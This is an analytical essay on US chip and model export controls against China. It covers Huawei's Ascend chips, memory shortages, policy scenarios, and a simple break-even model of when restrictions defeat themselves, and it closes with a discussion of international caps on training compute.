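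Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) says Chinese laboratories had been steadily catching up with their American rivals until now. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. By the conversion above, a nine-month lag would leave them with about a seventh of the leader's effective compute. But these are forecasts, several from anonymous sources, and no measurement yet shows the gap widening.

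The next year should provide a better test than DeepSeek did. Moonshot depends heavily on chips rented abroad, while Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. Both have lost some of their access to American models. If a chip shortage makes laboratories more inventive, Moonshot should produce more new compute-saving methods than Z.ai. It should fall further behind if the experiments it can't run matter more. Moonshot may make the comparison less clear by finding other chips, since it is already trying to rent more in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

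## Replacing the restricted chips with domestic ones

Chinese companies can also respond to a chip shortage by making chips at home. Inventors then improve a replacement for the missing input, as British engineers did when they adapted their machines to Indian cotton. Domestic chips add directly to China's compute, so China could in principle meet the capability test without better algorithms, but only by replacing all the compute that the restriction took away.

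### How a ban protects domestic chipmakers

A protective tariff taxes imports, which helps domestic producers sell goods that customers would otherwise reject as too expensive or not good enough. An export ban does the same for producers in the target country by leaving their customers unable to buy elsewhere, although a foreign government imposes it and nobody collects any tax.

Price comparisons by Epoch AI indicate how much protection Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would need against Nvidia's B300. Assuming the B300 costs $40,000 and Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs $20,000, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar. A tariff would have to be nearly 240%, raising the B300's price to about $135,000, to make the two chips equal on this measure. But they offer the same memory bandwidth (how fast a chip reads its memory) per dollar. For work that depends mainly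 on bandwidth, such as writing replies to users, Huawei might need protection only because its software is worse.

Larger sales make chip design more profitable (the market size effect). Chinese suppliers also invented more after the 2007 US rule. The restrictions hurt Chinese AI developers, who have to use worse chips than they would otherwise have bought.

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls pushed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips after decades of government pressure had failed to. Most companies had preferred foreign chips because they were better. After 2022 they had to consider that they might lose their foreign supply altogether, which gave them their own reasons to buy domestic chips.

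Chipmakers also learn from their customers, especially about software. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through a software platform called CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. Software can matter as much as hardware. In a test cited by Epoch AI, one Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. CUDA became good partly because leading AI laboratories pushed Nvidia's chips to their limits and exposed bottlenecks, which Nvidia then fixed. If a ban sends those users to Huawei, they help Huawei improve its software in the same way, which attracts more users who find more problems.

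This cycle has hardly begun. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (Irish Times, 2026) describes Huawei's goal as making Ascend chips able to run every AI model. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Chinese laboratories still relied mainly on Nvidia to train their most advanced models.

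Smuggling weakens the protection that export restrictions give Chinese chipmakers, because a laboratory with access to banned Nvidia chips has less need for Huawei's. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. Smuggling does not explain the whole gap, since China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, and the figures include ordinary servers.

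### Controls on chipmaking tools

Protection does little for domestic chipmakers if they can't get the machines they need to expand. The additional demand then mostly raises the price of domestic chips instead of leading to more or better ones.

The US and its allies restrict sales to China of advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. So SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the 5-nanometre class before the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process the Taiwanese company TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

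A ban on chips alone would come closest to a protective tariff, because Chinese factories could still buy the tools to serve their new customers. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, recommends the opposite, that the US sell chips but restrict tools, because it is "easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Chinese chipmakers would then face American competition as well as a shortage of equipment. In practice the US restricts both, so its chip rules increase demand for Chinese chips while its tool rules limit the supply.

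Controls on chipmaking equipment also protect Chinese equipment makers, just as chip controls protect Chinese chipmakers. According to CSIS, Chinese firms supplied about 10–15% of their home market for this equipment before the controls tightened and 35% in 2025. Their share was 40% in etching and thin-film deposition. Much of this equipment probably went to factories making older kinds of chip. Lithography machines are harder to replace. Former engineers of the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines, have reportedly built one in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, using parts from older ASML models. Epoch AI thinks Chinese efforts of this kind are unlikely to succeed until after 2030.

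The tool controls have probably influenced what Huawei tries to invent. Because SMIC cannot print smaller transistors, Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of them, rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the end of the year. Huawei reports that folding raised the transistor density of its 2026 phone chip by 54%. This looks like induced innovation, because a shortage of one kind of tool has directed research toward methods that need another. But it may not be enough for Huawei to catch up, since its first folded Ascend chip is due in 2030 and Nvidia is expected to stack much denser circuits in 2028.

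### Chinese AI chips in late 2026

Huawei now sells almost as many AI chips in China as Nvidia. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip subsidiary had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. The table shows IDC's count alongside Epoch AI's estimates for all of 2026. It converts output into the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same amount of arithmetic.

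| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments in China, first half of 2026 | 572,000 | 678,000 |
| Worldwide output, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Worldwide output in H100 equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 4-bit operations per second, Ascend 950DT and B300 | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| Memory bandwidth, Ascend 950DT and B300 | 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |

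Executives' claims about China's market differ from IDC's count. Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said his company's share there fell to zero.

Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and the high end of Epoch AI's range is only 6%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated about 4% for 2026, assuming Huawei would make two million chips, and 2% for 2027, assuming four million. Even 1.5 million may be too high for 2026. To ship that many, Huawei would have to deliver over 900,000 in the second half of the year, about 60% more than in the first. Cambricon is further from its goal, which was 500,000 chips in 2026 according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon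 targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Its share of IDC's count comes to about 100,000 in six months.

Each Huawei chip is also slow. Epoch AI calculates that the 950DT does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, which dates from 2022. Nvidia's B300 is, on paper, almost seven times as fast as the 950DT, and Nvidia's lead could grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. Feith, in *AI American Dream*, gives similar figures of five to eight times now and perhaps 17 times by 2027. In 2025 ITIF reported that analysts expected an earlier Ascend chip, the 910C, to match the H100, but that now looks much too optimistic.

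Huawei's customers, however, cannot legally buy Nvidia's B300. Huawei's 950DT is more than three times as fast as Nvidia's H20, but only about half as fast as the H200. Huawei's protection from Nvidia's competition therefore depends on which chips the US lets Nvidia sell to China, and it fell in January 2026, when the US began considering H200 sales.

Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips, and Huawei plans to ship one that links 8,192. But Huawei's network can't give every pair of chips a fast connection, so performance depends on keeping most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements showing how well this works.

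Manufacturing defects reduce output further. Nobody outside the companies knows SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that work. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* assumes a yield below 50%. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's yields are well below TSMC's. It also cites JP Morgan's estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with three months at TSMC for similar technology.

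Defects lower the yield of large chips most, because the chance that a piece of silicon is free of defects falls exponentially with its area. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. At the same density of defects, a piece with an area of *A* square millimetres has a yield of 0.7^(A/137), which is 12% at 800 square millimetres. By this formula, the 665-square-millimetre pieces in the 910C would yield about 18%, and the 400-square-millimetre pieces in the 950DT about 35%. Huawei probably made the 950DT's pieces smaller to get more working chips, giving up some speed per chip.

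The tightest limit at present is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before US restrictions took effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and estimates where Huawei gets the memory for this year's 1.5 million chips:

| Source of memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
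| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The 750,000 chips with slower memory are a version of the 950 that Huawei designed for reading users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but little memory bandwidth. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better at writing replies. The design saves one scarce input, HBM, in a chip meant to replace another, the restricted chips.

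Forecasters disagree about how soon China can make enough HBM. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* says that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is already shipping HBM equivalent to the type that South Korea's SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024, and calls the gap "one cycle, not one decade". But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own without naming the manufacturer. If that is right, China may not make even 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026.

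Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's. China would have much more memory by then, but Nvidia would be getting nine times as much arithmetic out of each gigabyte. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese factories, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028. Huawei has since brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters of a year. It also admitted that it could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

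### Rhodium's scenarios for 2027 and 2030

On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group published two scenarios for the gap in compute between the US and China. It measures the gap by dividing the compute installed in the US by all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. This gap is smaller than the one between Nvidia's output and Huawei's because Chinese companies also use American chips and chips from other Chinese makers.

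In the strict scenario, the US enforces its rules on smuggling and rented compute and withdraws the licences for H200s. This widens the gap in 2027 from 6-fold to 12-fold. In the transactional scenario, the US enforces the same rules but lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud providers. The gap in 2030 depends on how fast China's own chip production grows.

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if Chinese output grows fast |
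|---|---|---|---|
| Strict controls | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |
| Transactional approach | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |

Whether Chinese chip output grows fast or slowly, the gap in 2030 is larger under strict controls. Critics of the controls would reply that the growth rate depends on the policy, because strict controls give Chinese chipmakers more customers. If output grows fast under strict controls and slowly otherwise, the gap is fivefold under either policy. Even in this extreme case, strict controls don't meet the gap test by 2030, although China would own far more of its compute and the US could no longer take it away.

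A more moderate version of the critics' view favours the controls. If strict controls raised the chance of fast growth from 20% to 60%, the average compute gap would be 9.8-fold, compared with 4.6-fold under the transactional approach. These comparisons leave out any difference in algorithms.

Rhodium Group thinks the US will probably follow neither policy consistently, because officials fear Chinese retaliation and advisers to the White House gain and lose influence. China would then keep pursuing self-reliance, and the US would get only part of the benefit of strict controls.

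### How much the controls caused

China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022. ITIF lists national investment funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Huawei already had an AI chip in 2019, the Ascend 910, made by TSMC. Some of the growth in Huawei's output since then is poor evidence of Chinese innovation, because those chips were assembled from processors that were also made abroad. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites an estimate that Huawei got around the controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million Ascend processors made by TSMC.

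The best argument that the controls mattered is that subsidies alone had achieved little. CSIS puts public funding since 2014 at about $150 billion, yet customers remained reluctant to buy Chinese tools, and Chinese toolmakers began to gain market share quickly only after the controls. But worldwide demand for AI chips took off at about the same time, and the largest of the three national funds came in 2024, so the controls may not explain all of the gain. The overall change has not been dramatic either. China wanted to supply 70% of its own chips by the end of 2025 and supplied about 30%.

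US export limits and Chinese policy both contributed to Nvidia's loss of the Chinese market, and their effects are hard to separate. Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the market before the ban, in an interview quoted in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). By the time the US agreed to H200 sales, the Chinese government was already encouraging companies to buy domestic chips. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes the decline to both Beijing's policies and US limits. CSIS adds that Beijing wants companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly plans to cap imports.

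Beijing's policy is partly a response to the controls, since a government whose companies have lost a supplier has reason to avoid depending on that supplier again. This indirect effect might outlast the controls, because lifting them would not restore Beijing's trust. US controls probably made Chinese companies adopt domestic chips sooner. It is much less clear that they made those chips better, because the controls on chipmaking tools and memory were holding chipmakers back at the same time.

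### Selling chips to keep China dependent

The main strategic argument for letting Nvidia sell to China is that a ban protects Chinese chipmakers from competition, so allowing sales should hurt them. Laboratories that can buy Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for CUDA, and Huawei will lose revenue and the customers who could help it improve. Nvidia can spend its Chinese profits on research, and ITIF argues that American firms need sales outside the US to afford each new generation of chips. The US also keeps the option of cutting China off later, when doing so might matter more. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* describes conditional sales to approved customers as a bet on keeping this leverage.

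Supporters of the controls reply that China will try to replace American chips whatever the US does. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* says that China already has the motive to catch up and that selling it chips or tools would provide the means. Beijing held back H200 chips that the US had already approved, which supports the claim about motive. Selling chips to China cannot keep it dependent on them if Beijing prevents the purchases.

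The two sides disagree mainly about whether American chips would displace Chinese ones or add to them. Suppose Chinese companies want three million AI chips a year and domestic factories can make only 1.5 million. If Nvidia supplies the other 1.5 million, Huawei and its competitors can still sell everything they make, and China has twice as many chips. American sales reduce domestic output only once supply catches up with demand. Huawei's admission that it cannot meet demand suggests China is still well short of that point, so for now American sales would mostly add to China's compute.

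The case for selling Nvidia chips to China is stronger when it rests on software. Even if Huawei sold every chip it made, the most advanced laboratories could move their training to Nvidia and leave Huawei with less demanding customers. Competition would also lower Huawei's prices and profits. These losses could slow improvements to Huawei's CANN software and later Ascend chips, but Chinese laboratories would have more compute immediately.

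The more openly American officials describe chip sales as a way to keep China dependent, the more reason Beijing has to refuse them. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticises American policies for assuming that governments will readily give up sovereignty in return for American technology. If the US ever used its leverage by withholding chips, it would bring back the captive market for Chinese chipmakers that the sales were supposed to prevent. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, so the US should combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in its own research.

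### Limits on access to American models

The US has also restricted access to finished AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that this was the first time the US had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality fast enough, so it withdrew both models for everyone. International access to Fable returned on 1 July.

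Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity* that "coercion invites exit", and compare the order with American control of GPS, the satellite navigation system. Because the US could deny them the service, Europe built Galileo and China built BeiDou, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

Countries have an incentive to build their own leading AI models, as they do with chips, but few can. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the US and China control about 90% of the computing power used for them. They think most other countries can realistically run and govern AI models on their own hardware but cannot train leading ones.

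Customers can also switch suppliers instead of building their own replacements. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* says that European and Asian customers are looking for more reliable suppliers, and points to China's openly available models. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expects that countries worried about losing access may turn to Chinese AI. For most countries, then, limits on American models would encourage customers to switch more than to invent, and Chinese developers could gain foreign customers even though the limits were not aimed at them. The June order lasted less than three weeks for Fable, too short to show whether customers would leave.

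## When a restriction defeats itself over time

A restriction takes chips away at once, but better algorithms and domestic chips take years to develop. The restriction can therefore work well at first and defeat itself later. A simple model shows what determines how long that takes.

### A break-even model

The model is an illustration, not a forecast. A restriction divides the target's compute by a factor R, and the shortage adds g a year to the growth rate of the target's algorithmic efficiency. (R has nothing to do here with the earlier measure of diminishing returns.) Growth is continuous, so after t years the target's efficiency is e^(gt) times what it would have been. Its effective compute, as a multiple of what it would have had without the restriction, is

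e^(gt) / R

This returns to 1 after ln R / g years, and from then on the restriction meets the capability test. The sender adopts a share s of the extra gains. The target's effective compute relative to the sender's, again as a multiple of what it would have been, is

e^((1−s)gt) / R

This returns to 1 after ln R / ((1−s)g) years, when the restriction begins to meet the gap test.

Suppose R is 2, g is 0.22 and s is 0.5. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is a growth rate of ln 3, or 1.10. A g of 0.22 therefore means the shortage speeds up algorithmic progress by a fifth. The target regains its old level after about 3 years and its old position relative to the sender after about 6.

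| Years after the restriction | Target's effective compute, compared with no restriction | Target's position relative to the sender, compared with no restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 2.33 | 1.08 |

An R of about 2 is plausible for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, including rented and smuggled chips, out of about 20 million worldwide. According to ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), China accounted for 24% of world demand for semiconductors of all kinds in 2024. If China's share of AI compute would also be 24% without the controls, it would have the equivalent of 4.8 million H100s, which makes R about 1.7. ChinaTalk's range for China's current compute, 1.8 to 4.8 million, would put R between 1.0 and 2.7.

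The other two numbers, g and s, are guesses. Nobody has measured g for Chinese laboratories, and s depends on how much of their research they publish and whether American laboratories can use it. If the sender adopts everything, s is 1 and the target never regains its old position.

### What moves the break-even dates

The g in the model is a net figure, because a shortage of chips also slows research. Suppose a laboratory loses half its research compute, σ is 1 and compute is two thirds of research spending. Its research effort then falls to 63% of the old level. If progress is proportional to effort and the laboratory relies entirely on its own research, its algorithms improve by 0.41 a year less, which is almost twice the 0.22 it was supposed to gain. Most laboratories also learn a great deal from other people's publications. If only a quarter of a laboratory's progress comes from its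 own experiments, the loss is about 0.10 a year, which reduces g from 0.22 to 0.12.

Domestic chips shorten both periods by reducing R. They matter most for the gap test, because the sender can copy a published method but gains nothing from the target's domestic chips. But R falls only if domestic output grows faster than the compute the target would otherwise have bought. If Huawei cannot get foreign memory, its output is on course to shrink relative to Nvidia's, so R could well rise. A fixed limit on chip performance also raises R. At the rate Nvidia's chips have been improving, R would grow by about 0.48 a year, faster than g, unless the target kept buying more chips.

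The next table changes one thing at a time in the original example.

| Change to the example | Years to regain the old level | Years to regain the old relative position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| The restriction cuts compute to a quarter (R = 4) | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| Fewer experiments cost 0.10 a year | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| Domestic chips shrink R by 0.10 a year | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| R grows by 0.10 a year | 5.8 | 69 |
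| The extra growth halves every three years | 5.6 | Never |
| The sender adopts every gain | 3.2 | Never |

The least realistic assumption in the original example is that g stays constant, because researchers usually find the easy savings first. If the extra growth halves every three years, the extra gains eventually multiply efficiency by 2.6, which is enough to make up for losing half the compute unless the sender adopts half the gains. If the extra growth halves every two years, they multiply efficiency by only 1.9, and the target never regains even its old level.

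### Path dependence in research

Research is path-dependent when past work in one direction makes further work in that direction easier. Engineers who have spent years learning to use fewer chips have the skills and software to reduce chip use further. In the model, this path dependence keeps g from fading.

Path dependence matters most if the sender lifts the restriction. Suppose it does so after three years. The target gets its compute back and keeps its better algorithms, which are then 1.9 times as efficient as they would have been. Its effective compute almost doubles immediately, and its position relative to the sender is 1.4 times what it would have been without the restriction. Brookings predicted something similar once China can make its own advanced chips. A temporary restriction can therefore defeat itself sooner than a permanent one.

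The advantage would probably be smaller in practice. Without the restriction, the target would have discovered or copied many of the same methods a little later, so its head start would shrink. Methods developed on small training runs may also save less on large ones.

Evidence from the American Civil War suggests that the effects of inventions prompted by a shortage outlast the shift in research. British inventors lost interest in Indian cotton soon after the war, but Indian cotton kept its value relative to American cotton into the 1870s. If chip restrictions ended, China would keep its new factories and software as well as the knowledge it had gained.

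Path dependence can also hurt the target. Programmers who spend years adapting their software to Huawei's chips may find that little of that work is useful on better chips.

### How a government can discourage a rival's research

So far we have treated g as outside the sender's control, but the sender's policy also affects it. Bai, Jin and Lu (2025), in *Technological rivalry and optimal dynamic policy in an open economy*, worked out how a government would set taxes if it accounted for their effect on research abroad. They found that the government would want to influence foreign research even if markets were working efficiently.

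In the model, one country, Home, taxes its exports to another, Foreign. The tax raises prices in Foreign, so people there can afford less now than they expect to later, which pushes up the interest rate. A higher interest rate makes the future profits from an invention worth less today, so firms there do less research. But higher prices also lower real wages, which makes researchers cheaper to employ. The tax reduces research on balance if people strongly prefer to keep their consumption steady over time.

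The result also depends on whether Home can commit to future policy. If it can, Bai and colleagues find that it should tax exports heavily at first and promise to raise the tax less later than it would otherwise choose to. Foreign firms then expect relatively low prices, so they have less to gain from research now. If Home cannot commit, firms know it will be tempted to raise the tax again next year. Home then subsidises its own research instead, which makes its future exports cheaper and so also discourages research by Foreign's firms.

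For chips, this means the sender should want its rival to expect plentiful supplies later. The US has mostly done the opposite, since each time it tightens the rules, it gives Chinese companies reason to expect further tightening. In a discussion of the December 2024 controls, ChinaTalk compared them to removing puzzle pieces one at a time, which lets China replace each piece before it loses the next.

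The model fits chip controls only loosely. Its goods are all consumer goods, whereas chips are also an input to research, so an export tax on chips would slow research more directly. Foreign's government is passive in the main version. If it retaliates, both countries lose, but Foreign loses less than it would by doing nothing. The model also leaves out the spread of knowledge through trade. In *Optimal Trade Policy with International Technology Diffusion* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2024), Home lowers its export tax if exports help the other country learn and Home benefits from that country's progress. If the other country is a rival whose progress harms Home, the same reasoning supports a higher tax.

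### Lost sales and the sender's own research

A restriction can also meet the gap test because the country imposing it slows down. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, describe export controls as a tax on the companies that the US relies on for its lead. Losing the Chinese market gives these companies less reason to invest in research, through the market size effect.

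They argue that this mattered less in the Cold War because the government paid for most research. It funded 65% of American R&D in 1960 but only 19% in 2024, when businesses funded 75%. In 2022 China accounted for more than a fifth of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm. Companies lobby against the controls to protect such sales, which helps explain why the rules keep changing.

ITIF estimated, based on 2024 figures, that American chipmakers would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year if they could sell nothing to China. It assumed they would still spend 17.7% of their revenue on R&D, so R&D spending would fall by about $14 billion, or a quarter. Chinese chipmakers would pick up only $9 billion of the lost sales, less than half as much as South Korean ones. This scenario covers every kind of chip and goes far beyond current policy. In ITIF's mildest scenario, in which the US restricts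 sales only to listed companies, R&D spending would fall by about $1 billion.

If chip performance improves in proportion to R&D spending, ITIF's full ban would slow the growth of the sender's compute by about 0.12 a year. In the break-even model, the target would then regain its old relative position after 3 years instead of 6.3. In the mildest scenario, it would take 5.7 years. The target would not regain its old level of compute any sooner in either case, because slower American progress doesn't give it more compute.

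Spending figures so far show no such slowdown. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared R&D spending at 30 leading chip companies in the two years before and after the October 2022 controls. It rose by 68% at the affected companies and by 27% at the others. But the affected companies sold AI chips and the machines that make them, and demand for both took off soon after the controls. Their R&D could have grown even faster with Chinese sales. The 2019 restrictions on Huawei allow a fairer comparison because they came before the AI boom. R&D spending rose by about 30% in both groups.

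Studies of a wider range of firms have found costs. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York finding that affected American suppliers lost revenue after the 2022 controls and did not find new buyers. The US Census Bureau working paper *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026) found that American firms affected by the 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia also exported less of their other products, exported less to other countries, and had lower average payrolls. Neither result shows that firms did less research.

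For AI chips, the most obvious objection is that Nvidia already sells all it can make. Bloomfield and Gordon accept this for the short run but reply that companies plan research and new factories many years ahead, and supply may have caught up by then. They propose combining stricter controls with tax credits for the affected industries. This would cost taxpayers money, but it would reduce the trade-off that Ma and colleagues identify between keeping technology from China and sustaining American innovation.

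### Announced restrictions that let chips through

A chip restriction harms its target only to the extent that the target actually gets fewer chips, but the target decides how much to invest in alternatives based partly on how many chips it expects to lose. A government that announces a strict rule and enforces it badly may therefore give the target most of the incentive to innovate while doing it little harm.

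Suppose a restriction would halve the target's compute if everyone obeyed it, but smuggling adds a quarter to what is left. R is then 1.6 instead of 2. If g stays at 0.22 because the target still fears losing everything, the target regains its old level after 2.1 years and its old position after 4.3. The assumed quarter roughly matches Epoch AI's tally of allegedly diverted chips, which reached almost 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, while China had imported legally or made about four times as many.

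But smuggled chips also ease the shortage, which weakens the incentive to innovate. If g fell in proportion to ln R, the break-even dates would not change. Poor enforcement makes them earlier only if the target fears a worse shortage than it has.

Chinese companies have had good reason for such fears while continuing to get chips:

- **Smuggling:** China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.
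- **Renting:** the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. This was legal at the time. Chinese customers have also reserved computing power in South-East Asia for five to seven years.
- **Loose licensing:** Fuller (2023) found that the US went on licensing many sales of chipmaking tools after October 2022. He blames this for SMIC's ability to make the advanced chip in a Huawei phone in 2023.

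Tencent and other customers with long contracts now face the November 2026 rule on remote access. If officials enforce it, the actual shortage will move closer to the feared one. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted the systems that recommend products and posts on online shops and social media. Those systems run on the same kinds of chip as language models, so enforcement will depend partly on whether anyone checks what a data centre's customers use the chips for.

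Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls Washington's changing policy "the worst of both worlds", as do Bloomfield and Gordon. The drawbacks they describe are real, but frequent changes do not always help the target, because the hope of looser rules weakens its incentive to save chips. Changes hurt the restricting country most when a loose period lets the target stockpile chips and a strict period then convinces it that it needs alternatives.

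### The dispute over timing

People who agree on R, g and s can still disagree about chip controls because they expect the decisive years of AI development to come at different times. Rhodium Group wrote that with the October 2023 controls, the US was wagering that "time and innovation are on its side". In the model, time favors the target if g is steady and the sender if R keeps growing.

Supporters of strict controls often expect AI to take over AI research soon. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite experts whose median dates for this range from 2028 to 2033. Scher and colleagues think AI doing its own research could then far surpass human ability within months or a few years.

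The dates make a large difference. If a restriction with the original numbers began at the end of 2026, then at the end of 2028 the target would have 78% of its normal effective compute and 62% of its normal position relative to the sender. By the end of 2033, it would have passed both break-even points.

Self-accelerating progress would also make a given shortage cause a longer delay. At recent rates of progress, a laboratory with half the usual effective compute is only about three months behind. Now suppose that AI does the research and a laboratory's growth rate is proportional to its effective compute. If growth would become explosive after two years with all its chips, it would take four years with half of them. The same shortage would then delay the laboratory by two years instead of three months, if it learned nothing from its rivals and found no extra savings.

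On this view, the compute available in the next few years would matter a great deal, and what happens after 2030 would hardly matter. Chinese factories that open in 2030 would come too late to make much difference, as would most of the damage to American chip research.

Others expect AI to change economies more gradually. Chatham House argues that countries compete over how quickly businesses and the public adopt AI, as well as over who builds the best model first. Small, cheap models can help with adoption, and a shortage of chips encourages developers to make them. If the contest lasts for decades, a few years of delay matter less than the industry and research habits the target country has built by the end.

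Short timelines are a weaker argument for the existing controls than for new ones. The argument depends on the time between the start of a restriction and the decisive period, and the first controls date from October 2022. With the original numbers, a target restricted since then would have regained its old level by the end of 2026. The actual controls were much milder and leakier than the restriction in the model, so for much of that time China has lost less than half its compute, but it has had four years to prepare. Someone who expects the decisive period in 2028 has most reason to support measures that take away a lot of compute quickly, such as strict enforcement of the rule on rented chips.

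Mistakes also do more harm when timelines are short. If the US restricted chips now and lifted the restriction just before AI took over research, the target would enter that period with its full compute and better algorithms than it would have had without the restriction.

### Caps that bind every developer

Some people who fear rapid progress would rather slow everyone down than stay ahead. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted the agreement mentioned earlier, which the US and China would lead. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would cap training runs at 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) outside monitored data centres.

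The cap is not designed to favour any country, but the leader would give up the most. Scher and colleagues accept that the US would lose its lead. If every developer faced the same limit, extra chips would no longer help in training, and developers with the most efficient methods would have the advantage. Laboratories that had already learned to work with few chips might do well.

A safety cap is meant to keep AI below some dangerous level of capability. It can fail even if it meets neither the research test nor the capability test, because ordinary progress in algorithms eventually lets developers reach that level within the cap. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts the largest training runs at close to 10^27 operations, a thousand times the proposed limit of 10^24. The table shows how long it would take before a run at that limit could produce a model as capable as one trained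 with 10^27 operations using today's methods.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency under the cap | Years until 10^24 operations do the work of 10^27 |
|---|---|
| Threefold a year, as before | 6.3 |
| A fifth faster, because the cap prompts more research | 5.2 |
| Doubling every 13 months, because large gains need scale | 10.8 |
| None, because the agreement stops the research | Never |

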